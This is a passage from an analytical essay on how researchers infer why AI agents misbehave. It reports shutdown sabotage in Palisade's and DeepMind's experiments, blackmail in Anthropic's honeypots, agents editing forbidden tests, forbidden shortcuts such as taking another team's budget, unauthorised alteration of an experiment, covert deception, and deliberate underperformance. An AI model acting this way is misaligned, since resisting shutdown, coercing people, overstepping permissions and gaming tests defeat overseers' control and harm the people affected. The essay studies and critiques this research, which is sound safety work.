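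Unlike a hospital or a stretch of road, an agent can sometimes be returned to an earlier state. The researchers propose that an evaluator save the state of the agent and its environment partway through a run, change one element of the history that the agent sees, and let the run continue. The evaluator then compares the result with that of a run continued from the same saved state with the history unchanged. Researchers can similarly test a supposed motive by changing a prompt, or the effect of training data by leaving some of it out.

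The change should match the explanation being tested. If an early mistake supposedly caused the failure, the evaluator corrects it in the history. If the agent supposedly trusted a claim because of where it came from, the evaluator keeps the wording and changes the source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment of this kind with wrong claims in mathematics and logic. Models corrected a claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when the same words appeared as their own reasoning. An evaluator can also insert an error that never occurred, or replace part of the history with neutral text of the same length to check whether length alone matters.

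Editing the record of an agent's actions does not undo their effects on its environment. Suppose an agent deletes a file at step 5 and fails at step 20. If the evaluator removes the deletion from the record and restarts the agent at step 10, the file is still missing. The replay then measures only how seeing the deletion in the record affects the agent. Measuring the deletion's full effect requires restarting before step 5.

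The restored run also has to match the original, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp found this harder to guarantee than it seems. They saved 24 states in a test environment where tools failed at random, and used a fixed script instead of a language model so that nothing else would vary. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the random number sequence that decided which tool calls failed. When they restored that position too, all 24 matched.

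An evaluator who compared an edited replay with the original run could therefore have credited the edit with differences that came from the tool failures. Comparing an unedited replay with the original run reveals this problem, though comparing the copies with one another would not have. The proposed standard requires evaluators to report how often the unedited replay and the original run agree. In this test the mismatches never changed the final grade, so it is unclear how often they would alter a conclusion about a real agent.

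Replaying an agent's run from a saved state is still rare. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. By one model's classification, a single paper restored a saved state and continued the same agent. By the other's, three did. Exact replay may also be impossible with models that companies run on their own servers, because identical requests can produce different answers. Evaluators then have to repeat both versions of the run many times and compare how often each fails.

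### Randomising interventions during a run

*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effects of interventions within a run without replaying it. Whenever the agent reaches a suitable decision, the software intervenes with probability one half. For example, when a customer service agent proposes to cancel an order, the software randomly selects whether a reviewer checks the proposal first. The run then continues, with a new random choice at each later suitable decision.

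In ordinary use, staff tend to check the proposals that look risky. The checked runs may fail more often than the rest because they were riskier from the start, which makes checking look useless or harmful. Choosing at random which proposals to check removes this confounder.

The effect of a check also depends on later checks. Suppose a mistaken cancellation would ruin 10 runs in 100, and a check either at that point or at the next step would catch it. If there is no later check, the first one saves 10 runs. If the later check happens half the time, the first saves only 5, because the later one would have saved the other 5 anyway. Sawarni and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of a check separately for runs where later checks remain random and runs with no later checks. They also estimate the gain from checking every proposal of a certain kind throughout a run, which is not simply the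 sum of the effects of the individual checks.

The estimate with random later checks needs the fewest assumptions, because it compares runs that the experiment produced. If ten decisions remain, only one run in 1,024 will have no later checks by chance, so estimating the effect without later checks requires a statistical model of how the effect varies. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the model.

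In a simulated shop, checking the agent's proposals improved its success with several kinds of order. In a second set of tasks, the effect varied with the agent and the skill required. The third experiment gave coding agents hostile feedback at random points to find out when they were most vulnerable. The feedback made agents more likely to edit tests they were forbidden to change, especially in some situations, such as when they had almost finished but the tests contradicted one another. An average over all decisions would have hidden these differences.

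These experiments measure the effect of an intervention, which someone deciding where to place human reviewers needs to know. They don't show why the agent failed without the intervention. If checking cancellations prevents failures, the cause could be the model, an unclear description of the cancellation tool or a scaffold that dropped part of the customer's request.

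## Shutdown resistance in language models, read as self-preservation

People often explain an AI agent's alarming behaviour by elimination. If the agent did not malfunction and nobody asked it to misbehave, they conclude that it had a motive of its own. In 2025, some news outlets reasoned this way about language models that had blocked their own shutdown, and claimed that the models had a survival drive. Palisade Research, which had reported the behaviour, thought a different explanation more likely. Researchers at Google DeepMind found a wording of the instructions that stopped the behaviour in the three models they tested.

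### The Palisade experiments

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes Palisade's set-up. A model uses text commands on a computer to request and solve a series of easy maths problems, one at a time. Partway through, a message warns that the machine will shut down when the model requests the next problem. The model can make the request anyway and leave the task unfinished, or it can interfere with the shutdown, for instance by rewriting the shutdown script.

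OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of the first 100 runs. The researchers then added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down", but three OpenAI models still sometimes resisted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied once they had this instruction. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without it.

Palisade later extended the work to thirteen models. The philosopher David Thorstad summarises the results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). When not instructed to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted it in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding such an instruction to the user's message lowered the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction" reduced its rate to 2%.

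Palisade also found more resistance when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt. Developers use this prompt to give the model instructions, which it receives before the user's message and should normally give more weight. The placement may be why Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different result for Grok 4, whose resistance rose from 93% to 97% under the strictest wording.

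### What Palisade and the press said about motive

In July 2025 Schlatter and colleagues wrote that they could not say for certain why the models resisted shutdown. They tested self-preservation as an explanation by adding a warning that the model would "never run again" after the shutdown. Resistance rose substantially in all the models they tested. They concluded that models sometimes show survival-oriented behaviour, but cautioned that the warning was unrealistic and that the models had probably recognised it as fiction. In the discussion below the post, one author called a survival drive "merely one hypothesis" and mostly not a good explanation.

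In an October update, Palisade said the most likely cause was reinforcement learning, which may teach some models to put finishing a task ahead of following instructions. It thought survival behaviour and unclear instructions could not be the whole explanation.

Live Science quoted this explanation near the end of an article that opened by attributing the survival-drive claim to Palisade. ARY News' *Palisade Research reveals AI models have their own survival drive* (2025) presented the drive as fact in its headline, though its first sentence said only that models "could be developing" one.

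A technical fault is an unlikely cause of the resistance, because rewriting a script takes several deliberate steps and models could often repeat the instruction they had just disobeyed. This gives the argument for a survival drive some force, but crediting the behaviour to that drive alone repeats McKeown's mistake with nutrition, because several other explanations remain. The model had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent this. Its training may have rewarded finished tasks above all. The setting was artificial enough to look like a puzzle, and the model may have been imitating stories about machines that resist being shut down.

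Repeating the same experiment cannot show which of these explanations is correct. Suppose an observer considers a survival drive and a drive to finish the task equally likely, and expects either one to produce sabotage in 80% of runs. After seeing sabotage in 80 of 100 runs, or in 800 of 1,000, the observer should still consider the two equally likely. To tell them apart, the observer needs an experiment in which the two drives would produce different results.

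### Google DeepMind's re-examination

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda ran such experiments in July 2025 and reported them in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They reconstructed the environment from Palisade's transcripts and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five versions.

| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
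| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The 93% in the first row includes more than sabotage. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Gemini often tried to submit its answers early or save its work. Sometimes it issued no command, treating that as the way to accept the shutdown. The scoring rule therefore counted some harmless behaviour as failure, as with the unreadable answers in Gringras's study.

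To prevent that misunderstanding, the third version also told Gemini to keep requesting problems. This version changed two things at once, so the rise from 84% to 100% cannot show how much each contributed. The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini, which never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

Palisade had meanwhile tried its own clearer instructions, after commenters blamed the resistance on the conflict between the two tasks. These reduced resistance but did not end it. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's prompts in their own environment and confirmed that these worked less well than DeepMind's.

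Palisade's wording leaves little doubt about which instruction takes priority, so confusion about priority is probably not the whole explanation. But the remaining resistance is not evidence of a survival drive, because a model trained to finish tasks above all else would also ignore an instruction to allow shutdown.

### Testing one explanation at a time

A better test states beforehand what each explanation predicts, then changes one feature of the experiment. For the changes that Palisade and DeepMind made, the predictions would be roughly these:

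| Change | Drive to survive | Drive to finish the task | Unclear priority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that shutdown comes first | Resistance continues | Resistance may continue | Resistance stops | Stopped with DeepMind's wording, not always with Palisade's |
| Request shutdown after the task | Resistance continues | Resistance stops | Resistance stops | Stopped |
| Warn that the model will never run again | Resistance rises | No change | No change | Rose |
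| Give a similar warning with clear instructions | Resistance appears | No change | No change | Little or none |

The second row is the best evidence against a strong survival drive. An emphatic order to accept shutdown might merely override a wish to survive. Moving the shutdown to the end removes its conflict with the task without adding such an order, and all three of DeepMind's models then complied in every run.

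The third row is the best evidence for a survival motive, but the effect seems to depend on the other instructions. A commenter on Palisade's post rewrote the task so that a model earned points for solving problems until it received a shutdown notice, and after that only for shutting down. Resistance fell to 0 runs in 100 for o3 and o4-mini and 1 in 100 for codex-mini. When the commenter added a warning much like Palisade's, o4-mini resisted in 2 runs in 100 and the other two in none. The warning may therefore matter only when the instructions leave the model some choice, which is compatible with a weak preference for survival. The warning could also make the scene more dramatic and lead the model to play a part.

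Changing a prompt can alter more than the experimenter intends. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the model reads a document saying that it will lose its chance of deployment if it scores above 50% in arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 deliberately scored low in about 60% of runs, which could look like self-preservation, but its reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score. When the researchers removed a confusing sentence, lengthened the document and marked the passage about consequences as one that models should ignore, the rate of low scores fell to 6.5%, close to R1's ordinary error rate.

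Kroiz and colleagues conclude that confusion fully explained the low scores. But a model that ignores the passage about consequences has less reason to protect itself, so their change may have reduced that motive as well as the confusion. A cleaner test would include a plain statement that the user wants the model's best score and keep the threat as prominent as before.

### What a fall to zero shows

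A fall to zero shows that the behaviour depends on whatever the experimenter changed. It also puts an upper limit on how often the behaviour still occurs under the new instructions. If an event does not occur in n independent runs, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/n, which is 0.3% for Gemini's 1,000 runs and 0.6% for 500 runs.

BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, an independent replication written during a one-week project, supports DeepMind's result. It used Palisade's code and method of counting sabotage. OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow shutdown, and in none of 100 runs with prompts adapted from DeepMind's. The true rate under the new prompts could still be as high as 3%, a looser limit than DeepMind's. The environment and the measure stayed the same, so neither can explain the fall.

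A model that shows zero resistance may still have a preference for survival that a clear instruction outweighs, just as Mill's three-ton body stays on the ground despite an upward pull. Zero resistance in one environment also doesn't guarantee compliance in another. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept both points, and claim only that this environment is too sensitive to wording to provide strong evidence of a survival drive. They also did not test Grok 4, the model that had resisted most persistently in Palisade's later work.

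A commenter on the post argued that the distinction between finishing a task and surviving matters less than it seems. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal (instrumental convergence), so a model could work this out on each new task and resist shutdown without valuing survival in itself. A co-author replied that a model which takes its goals from its instructions is much safer than one with a lasting goal of its own, because developers can instruct it to put allowing shutdown above everything else.

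The commenter is right that a model that resists shutdown only to finish its task could be dangerous, since knowing the reason does little to help an operator who needs to stop it. But the reason does affect the remedy, because clearer instructions may be enough for a model that misjudges priorities, while a model that acts to preserve itself might find ways around them.

### Why a stated reason is weaker evidence

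When Palisade asked the models to explain their actions, many of the responses acknowledged the sabotage and gave the need to finish the task as the reason. One response included the sentence "I followed the developer instructions to override shutdown", although the model's instructions were the opposite.

Another reason the models gave failed an experimental test. When the instruction to allow shutdown was in the user's message, they often said they had ignored it to follow the developer's higher-ranking instructions. If that had been the cause, moving the shutdown instruction to the system prompt should have reduced resistance, but resistance increased.

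The reasoning a model writes before it acts is better evidence of why it acted than an explanation it gives afterwards, but it still does not directly record the cause. Gemini's reasoning after the shutdown message sometimes included speculation about whether the message was part of the real challenge. It did so in 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction and 89% of those with one. This supports the idea that the artificial setting mattered, but a model can mention a possibility without acting on it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda used the reasoning to find an explanation and then tested it by changing the prompt.

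The reasons a model gives for its behaviour can differ from the causes that experiments find. In *Why did my model do that?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues studied a behaviour other than shutdown resistance. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client used its product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi added a warning to the email in 65% of runs and cited many reasons at once, including the law and the investors' interests. Removing the ethical content from the files cut the rate to 35%. This drop was about three times the effect of any other single change, although ethics was not the reason Kimi cited most often.

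Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. Replacing Myanmar with Sweden made no difference at first, but lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once the researchers removed several stronger reasons. Testing causes together can reveal such effects, though the number of versions to run grows quickly.

### Newer models

Researchers still infer motives from behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested this could reflect a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". Fortune also mentioned a simpler possibility, that models copy the protective behaviour found in human writing.

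Some newer tests change only the model's stake in a decision. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a benchmark called TBSP, in which a model decides whether a newer system should replace an older one, acting as the older system in one version and the newer one in the other. If the model invents costs of switching when it would be replaced, but dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement, this suggests a bias towards its own side. The result does not show whether the model wants to survive or is playing its assigned role.

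*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on seven office and computing tasks. Each task offered a shortcut, such as disabling a shutdown control or taking another team's budget. The study varied the possible causes separately, though it did not repeat Palisade's experiment. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 had none.

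Models took a shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the permitted route to finishing the task was open, and in 37 when it was blocked, while adding an existential threat changed the count by only one run. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models used it less if it did not help with the task. These results fit a drive to finish tasks better than a drive to survive. However, shortcuts were so rare when the permitted route was open that the study could have missed a small effect of the threat. Also, only some of the tasks involved a shutdown.

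Clearer rules also reduced shortcuts here, but did not eliminate them. A follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts. When the permitted route was blocked, the models took a shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4. Most of those came from the budget task, where a single forbidden transfer would immediately solve the problem.

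## The fall in Claude's blackmail rate after new safety training

In June 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models would blackmail a person to avoid shutdown. According to the Indian Express article *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of the email system at a fictional company, Summit Bridge, and told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The emails implied that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to take the model offline and was having an affair.

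In a text-only version of this test, Opus 4 chose blackmail 96% of the time, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2025) reports similar rates for other developers' models: 96% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

In May 2026, Anthropic announced in *Teaching Claude why* that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in the test. The announcement also described several new training methods. A longer technical post, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), reported the experiments behind them, which are good evidence that some of the methods work. But the blackmail rates of 96% and zero come from different models, and Anthropic had changed a lot between them.

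### What changed between Opus 4 and the later models

Haiku models are Anthropic's smallest, so Opus 4 and Haiku 4.5 differ in size as well as in training. Anthropic also trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on artificial scenarios that resembled the test. From Opus 4.5 onwards, it used the methods in the announcement, which include training on advice about ethical dilemmas and on stories about well-behaved AI. Kutasov and colleagues say it also made "more prosaic improvements" to its training data, environments and rewards, but they do not estimate the effect of these changes.

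The test had become well known, so the training data of a model that Anthropic pretrained after June 2025 may include descriptions of it. Newer Claude models are also more likely to generate statements that they are being tested, although Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects of this on behaviour.

The order of these changes weakens the case for crediting the new methods with the whole fall. The first two models to score at or near zero were the two that had been trained on similar scenarios. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, before Opus 4.5, the first model for which Anthropic says it used the new methods. Anthropic may have used some of these methods earlier, on Haiku 4.5, but that model's score is weak evidence that they work. Opus 4.5 is better evidence because it scored 0% without training on similar scenarios.

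The early scores were also not exactly zero. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers a wider set of tests, in which a model could also sabotage a rival AI's research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions in 2 of about 52,000 runs. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* reports an "almost perfect" rate of good behaviour, with a handful of bad cases that may have been misunderstandings. The card gives no full results because Haiku 4.5 so often said it was being tested. The later claim of a perfect score may still be correct, since it concerns blackmail and the bad cases may have come from other scenarios.

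Two failures in 52,000 runs is a very low rate, but the runs are variants of a few basic scenarios. They give a very precise estimate of how Sonnet 4.5 behaves in those scenarios and much less evidence of how it behaves in others.

### Experiments on a single model

Kutasov and colleagues avoided most of these problems by changing the training of one model at a time. They mainly used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, or the base versions of these models, which have only been pretrained. Anthropic pretrained both before publishing the blackmail test, so their pretraining data could not have included descriptions of it.

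The main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour in three honeypots, which are test scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The scenarios involved blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs before any extra training.

As a first attempt, the researchers generated thousands of scenarios similar to the honeypots, collected Sonnet 4's responses and used another model to remove the misaligned ones. Training on about 10,000 of the remaining examples, or 30 million tokens, reduced the rate only to 15%.

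Next, the researchers generated responses with added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans, and deleted the instructions before training. The model refused in these examples too, but it discussed its values and obligations at more length. Training on the best set of this kind reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

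Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training examples matter more than the actions. They repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 examples in each set and got similar results, so the size of the sets does not explain the difference. But the best set of added instructions called for transparency, respect for rules and deference to humans as well as ethical reasoning, and any of these could have contributed. The experiment shows that the way a model refuses makes a large difference to what it learns, but not which part of the refusal matters most.

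The third dataset contained conversations in which the user, rather than Claude, faces a dilemma and Claude helps them think it through. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs but declines to name a threshold, because it thinks the operators and executives should decide. Three million tokens of this advice produced about the same improvement as the much larger honeypot datasets.

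Anthropic calls this a 28-fold gain in efficiency, which matches a comparison with the 85-million-token set. The advice set is only about ten times smaller than the 30-million-token set, which reached 3%.

The last group of experiments used documents instead of conversations. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the model should think and behave. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write blog posts, podcast transcripts and other texts about the constitution, along with stories in which AI characters behave well. They trained a base model on these documents, then on a small set of ordinary chats. The blackmail rate was 19% with a large set of documents that emphasised the stories, compared with 65% without the documents.

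| Added training | Starting model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in similar scenarios, 30 million tokens | Sonnet 4 | Average of three honeypots | 22% | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | Sonnet 4 | Average of three honeypots | 22% | about 3% |
| Advice on dilemmas, 3 million tokens | Sonnet 4 | Average of three honeypots | 22% | about 1% |
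| Constitutional documents and stories | Base model, then ordinary chats | Blackmail | 65% | 19% |

The 1% for advice follows from a later comparison in the post, although its introduction gives the result as zero.

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether such gains survive reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. They prepared four versions of a small model, three of them with constitutional documents, and gave all four the same reinforcement learning for harmless behaviour. The versions that started out better behaved stayed ahead.

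In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues made safety training more varied by adding tool descriptions and more complex instructions to ordinary chats. The model never needed the tools, but its honeypot scores improved faster. The researchers describe the gain as small but significant.

### Why the percentages cannot be combined

Together, these results can seem to explain nearly all of the fall. The documents reduced blackmail to 19/65 of its earlier rate, and the responses with more ethical reasoning reduced misbehaviour to 3/22 of its earlier rate. Applying both reductions to Opus 4's 96% gives 96% × 19/65 × 3/22, or about 4%. An analyst might therefore credit these two methods with 92 of the 96 percentage points, leaving 4 for everything else.

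The calculation is wrong because its three starting figures describe different things. The 96% is for Opus 4 in one version of the blackmail test. The 65% is for a base model with only light training in how to chat, and the 22% is for a finished Sonnet 4, averaged over three tests. That average could come from rates of 60% for blackmail and 4% and 2% on the other two tests, or from 22% on all three. To bring the average down to 3%, a method would have to reduce blackmail a great deal in the first case and all three kinds of misbehaviour in the second.

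Even with the same starting point, the reductions might not multiply, since the separate gains in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations did not. Kutasov and colleagues found that their methods add to one another's benefits, but two methods that both teach Claude about its constitution probably overlap.

### Training on scenarios that resemble the test

A held-out evaluation is a test whose scenarios nobody used, or closely imitated, in training. Without one, an evaluator cannot tell whether a model has learned to behave better or has learned how to behave in that test. The fall in the measured rate has two parts:

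fall on the test = general improvement + improvement specific to similar scenarios

Suppose training reduces misbehaviour from 20% to 2% in scenarios like those in the training data, but only from 20% to 16% in other, equally difficult scenarios. A test that uses scenarios like the training data would show an 18-point fall, but only 4 points would carry over to other scenarios. Crediting the training with an 18-point improvement in the model's general behaviour would be residual attribution, where the omitted term is the 14-point improvement specific to scenarios like the training data.

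In Anthropic's experiments, training Sonnet 4 on scenarios that resembled the honeypots lowered its honeypot scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in a broad automated audit, in which another AI model tries out many kinds of situation. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes the test less able to reveal any remaining problem.

The same thing seems to have happened to a released model. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. It still scored better than its predecessors on every measure of harmful autonomous action in Anthropic's audit. Kutasov and colleagues tested the practice scenarios separately and found no such general improvement, so most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement probably came from the other changes to its training.

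Although the advice dataset looks very different from the honeypots, it was not developed independently of them. The process that generated it began with a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, which was a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its interests. The researchers also tried many variants and highlighted the best, so the dataset's score is probably partly due to luck, as were the crash counts that qualified sites for speed cameras.

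The automated audit is a better check than the honeypots because it covers far more. On an older version of the audit, the model trained on advice did better than the models trained on honeypots in the overall misaligned behaviour category. This is the best evidence that the model learned something general from the advice.

### Ruling out two of three causes

Kutasov and colleagues also considered three explanations for why the Claude 4 models had blackmailed people. Safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident. Training for other purposes, such as coding, might have had a harmful side effect. Or safety training might have been incomplete, so that in unfamiliar situations the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining.

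The researchers now think the third explanation is largely right. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the safety data was ordinary conversations, with no examples of an agent using tools. Better safety data and better documents both reduced misbehaviour, and these gains persisted through reinforcement learning. Even the model trained without the documents improved during that stage. The researchers take these results as evidence against the other two explanations.

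The reinforcement learning in that experiment was aimed only at harmless behaviour, and it made the model better behaved. This is useful evidence against the first explanation. It is little evidence against the second, because the run did not include the reinforcement learning for coding and other skills that might have caused the harm. The model was also small, and a side effect might differ in one the size of Opus 4.

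The experiments with constitutional documents provide stronger evidence for the third explanation. The base model blackmailed in more than 60% of runs after only supervised training, in which it learned to imitate example responses from ordinary chats. So a model can acquire the tendency without undergoing reinforcement learning itself, although the example chats came from a model that was undergoing reinforcement learning.

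This does not show that later training added nothing in Opus 4. To test whether it added anything, Anthropic could train two otherwise identical models, one with the suspect coding environments and one without. Kutasov and colleagues give this kind of comparison as an example of their usual practice but do not report one for capability training.

### The step credited with a 19-fold reduction

To write the advice dataset, Claude turned parts of the constitution into scenarios, drafted a user's question for each, and then reviewed and improved the question. Next, it wrote a response under added instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, it reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit that part better.

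Kutasov and colleagues tested two of these steps by leaving out each in turn, regenerating the dataset and training a new model on it. The rate of misbehaviour was 2% without the review of the questions, which was within the margin of error of the full process, and 19% without the final rewriting. They conclude that rewriting "accounts for a 19x reduction in misalignment rate".

The result shows that rewriting matters a great deal when all the other steps are in place, but not what it would achieve without them. Claude was rewriting responses to scenarios that earlier steps had made realistic and difficult, and the same rewriting might teach a model much less if the scenarios were dull.

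Ablation can also make a useful step look unimportant. The added instructions and the final rewriting both push responses towards the constitution, so the rewriting may make up for missing instructions. Removing only the instructions would then change little, even if they were helpful.

The factor of 19 is also imprecise because it comes from dividing by a very small number. It implies a rate of about 1% for the full process. If that 1% is rounded, the true rate could be from 0.5% to 1.5%, and the reduction from 13-fold to 38-fold. If the true rate were 2%, which the researchers regard as statistically indistinguishable from 1%, the factor would be about 9.5.

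The difference in percentage points is more stable. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs before training, 19% after training on responses without the final rewriting, and about 1% after training on the full dataset. Adding the final rewriting to the other steps therefore lowered the rate by about 18 points, while the other steps on their own lowered it by about 3.

It is still unclear why rewriting works. The final step gives Claude a second attempt at the response, shows it the relevant part of the constitution and asks it to look for faults. Removing the step removes all three at once. A further ablation could keep the second attempt but leave out the constitution.

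### Stories about evil AI as the original cause

Most press coverage concentrated on where the behaviour came from. Anthropic had posted on X that it believed the behaviour originally came from internet text in which AI is evil and wants to preserve itself. Headlines such as *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* (Thubron, 2026) gave the cause without the words "we believe".

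Kutasov and colleagues support this view partly with the success of their positive stories. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AI characters that follow the constitution, and it misbehaved less. The stories were not about blackmail. The researchers think the stories changed the model's expectations of how an AI behaves, which it had most likely learned from science fiction.

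But a remedy can work without addressing the original cause. A speed camera may reduce crashes on a bend where the road surface is the real fault. Stories about good AI could likewise teach a model to behave well whether its bad behaviour came from science fiction, from thrillers about human blackmailers or from working out that blackmail would serve its goal. The stories should help in all three cases, so their success doesn't show which explanation is right.

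The comparison also lacked a useful control, because the other model in the experiment had no story training. Some of the improvement might therefore have come from reading about kind and ethical characters of any sort, human or artificial. Training a third model on the same amount of fiction about admirable people would help to show whether it matters that the characters are artificial. Kutasov and colleagues say they are unsure which features of the stories matter.

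One experiment supports part of their explanation more directly. The researchers changed the name of the AI that Sonnet 4 was playing in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude. This suggests that safety training had attached good behaviour partly to the character of Claude.

This result is what one would expect if the model falls back on pretraining when safety training does not apply, but it does not show which pretraining texts were responsible. The rate was still quite high under the name Claude, so playing a different character cannot be the whole explanation. The scenario involved sabotage rather than blackmail, so the effect on blackmail could be larger or smaller.

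Researchers could test directly whether stories about hostile AI cause blackmail by removing them from the pretraining data, training a new model and comparing its blackmail rate with that of a model trained on the full data. This would be expensive, but they could start with small models. It would be cheaper to train an existing base model on more of these stories and see whether it blackmails more often. An increase would show that such stories can cause blackmail, but not that they caused it in Opus 4.

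Futurism's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* criticised Anthropic for blaming the internet when avoiding such problems is the company's job. The criticism is fair to the post on X but less fair to the research, where Anthropic also blames its own safety training for failing to discourage the behaviour. Even if science fiction was the original source, better safety training might have prevented the blackmail.

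The Next Web (2026) also oversimplified the remedy by crediting the zero scores to one new dataset, in which fictional AI characters face similar situations and explain why they choose differently. This description merges two of Anthropic's methods: practice scenarios that placed Claude itself in similar situations, and stories about fictional characters that were not written around such situations. Neither was the only change to the released models.

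### Other scenarios and outside checks

Kutasov and colleagues say that scoring 0% on the current tests does not guarantee safety in every situation, and that Anthropic's audits cannot yet rule out scenarios in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action. They ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence on how the methods work in larger ones. They also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environments reward cheating.

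The experiments depend on Anthropic's base models and training data, so outsiders would find it hard to repeat them exactly. Another developer could try the same methods on its own models, and a similar improvement would be strong evidence that the methods work generally. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other base models may respond differently and that undocumented details may matter.

Newer Claude models still override their operators in some simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, put models in charge of a fictional AI experiment that the models had objected to. Several Claude models, including Opus 4.5, sometimes blocked or altered the experiment without permission, although they told the team what they had done. This is much less serious than blackmail, but it is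 unauthorised action by a model that scores 0% on the blackmail test.

The two sets of results do not show whether Claude's behaviour has improved or worsened since Opus 4, because Lynch and colleagues were deliberately looking for failures and refined this scenario by trying it on certain models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the same reason, their rates do not measure how often such failures would happen in ordinary use.

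## Anti-scheming training and models that notice they are being tested

After safety training, a model may misbehave less in tests because it has learned to behave better, or because it has learned to recognise tests and behave well during them. Both can produce the same recorded failure rate. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, encountered this problem in a joint study published in September 2025. Their training reduced covert behaviour about thirtyfold, but it also made the models more likely to state that they were being tested.

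### The training and its results

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) examines scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Current models do not form the coherent long-term plans this would require, so the researchers measured a simpler behavior, covert action, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task.

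In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Hobbhahn (2025) describes how he and his colleagues trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. They wrote a short set of principles, the first of which prohibits covert actions and strategic deception. They showed the models these principles, collected their responses to training scenarios, and kept those in which a model acted openly and reasoned from the principles. They then trained the models to produce such responses without seeing the principles. Finally, they used reinforcement learning and based rewards only on the models' actions, not their reasoning.

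In the main training scenarios, a model could finish its task only by secretly breaking a rule, and the right response was to refuse and report the conflict. A model could get a perfect score on these by refusing everything, so the researchers added scenarios that looked almost the same but had an honest solution.

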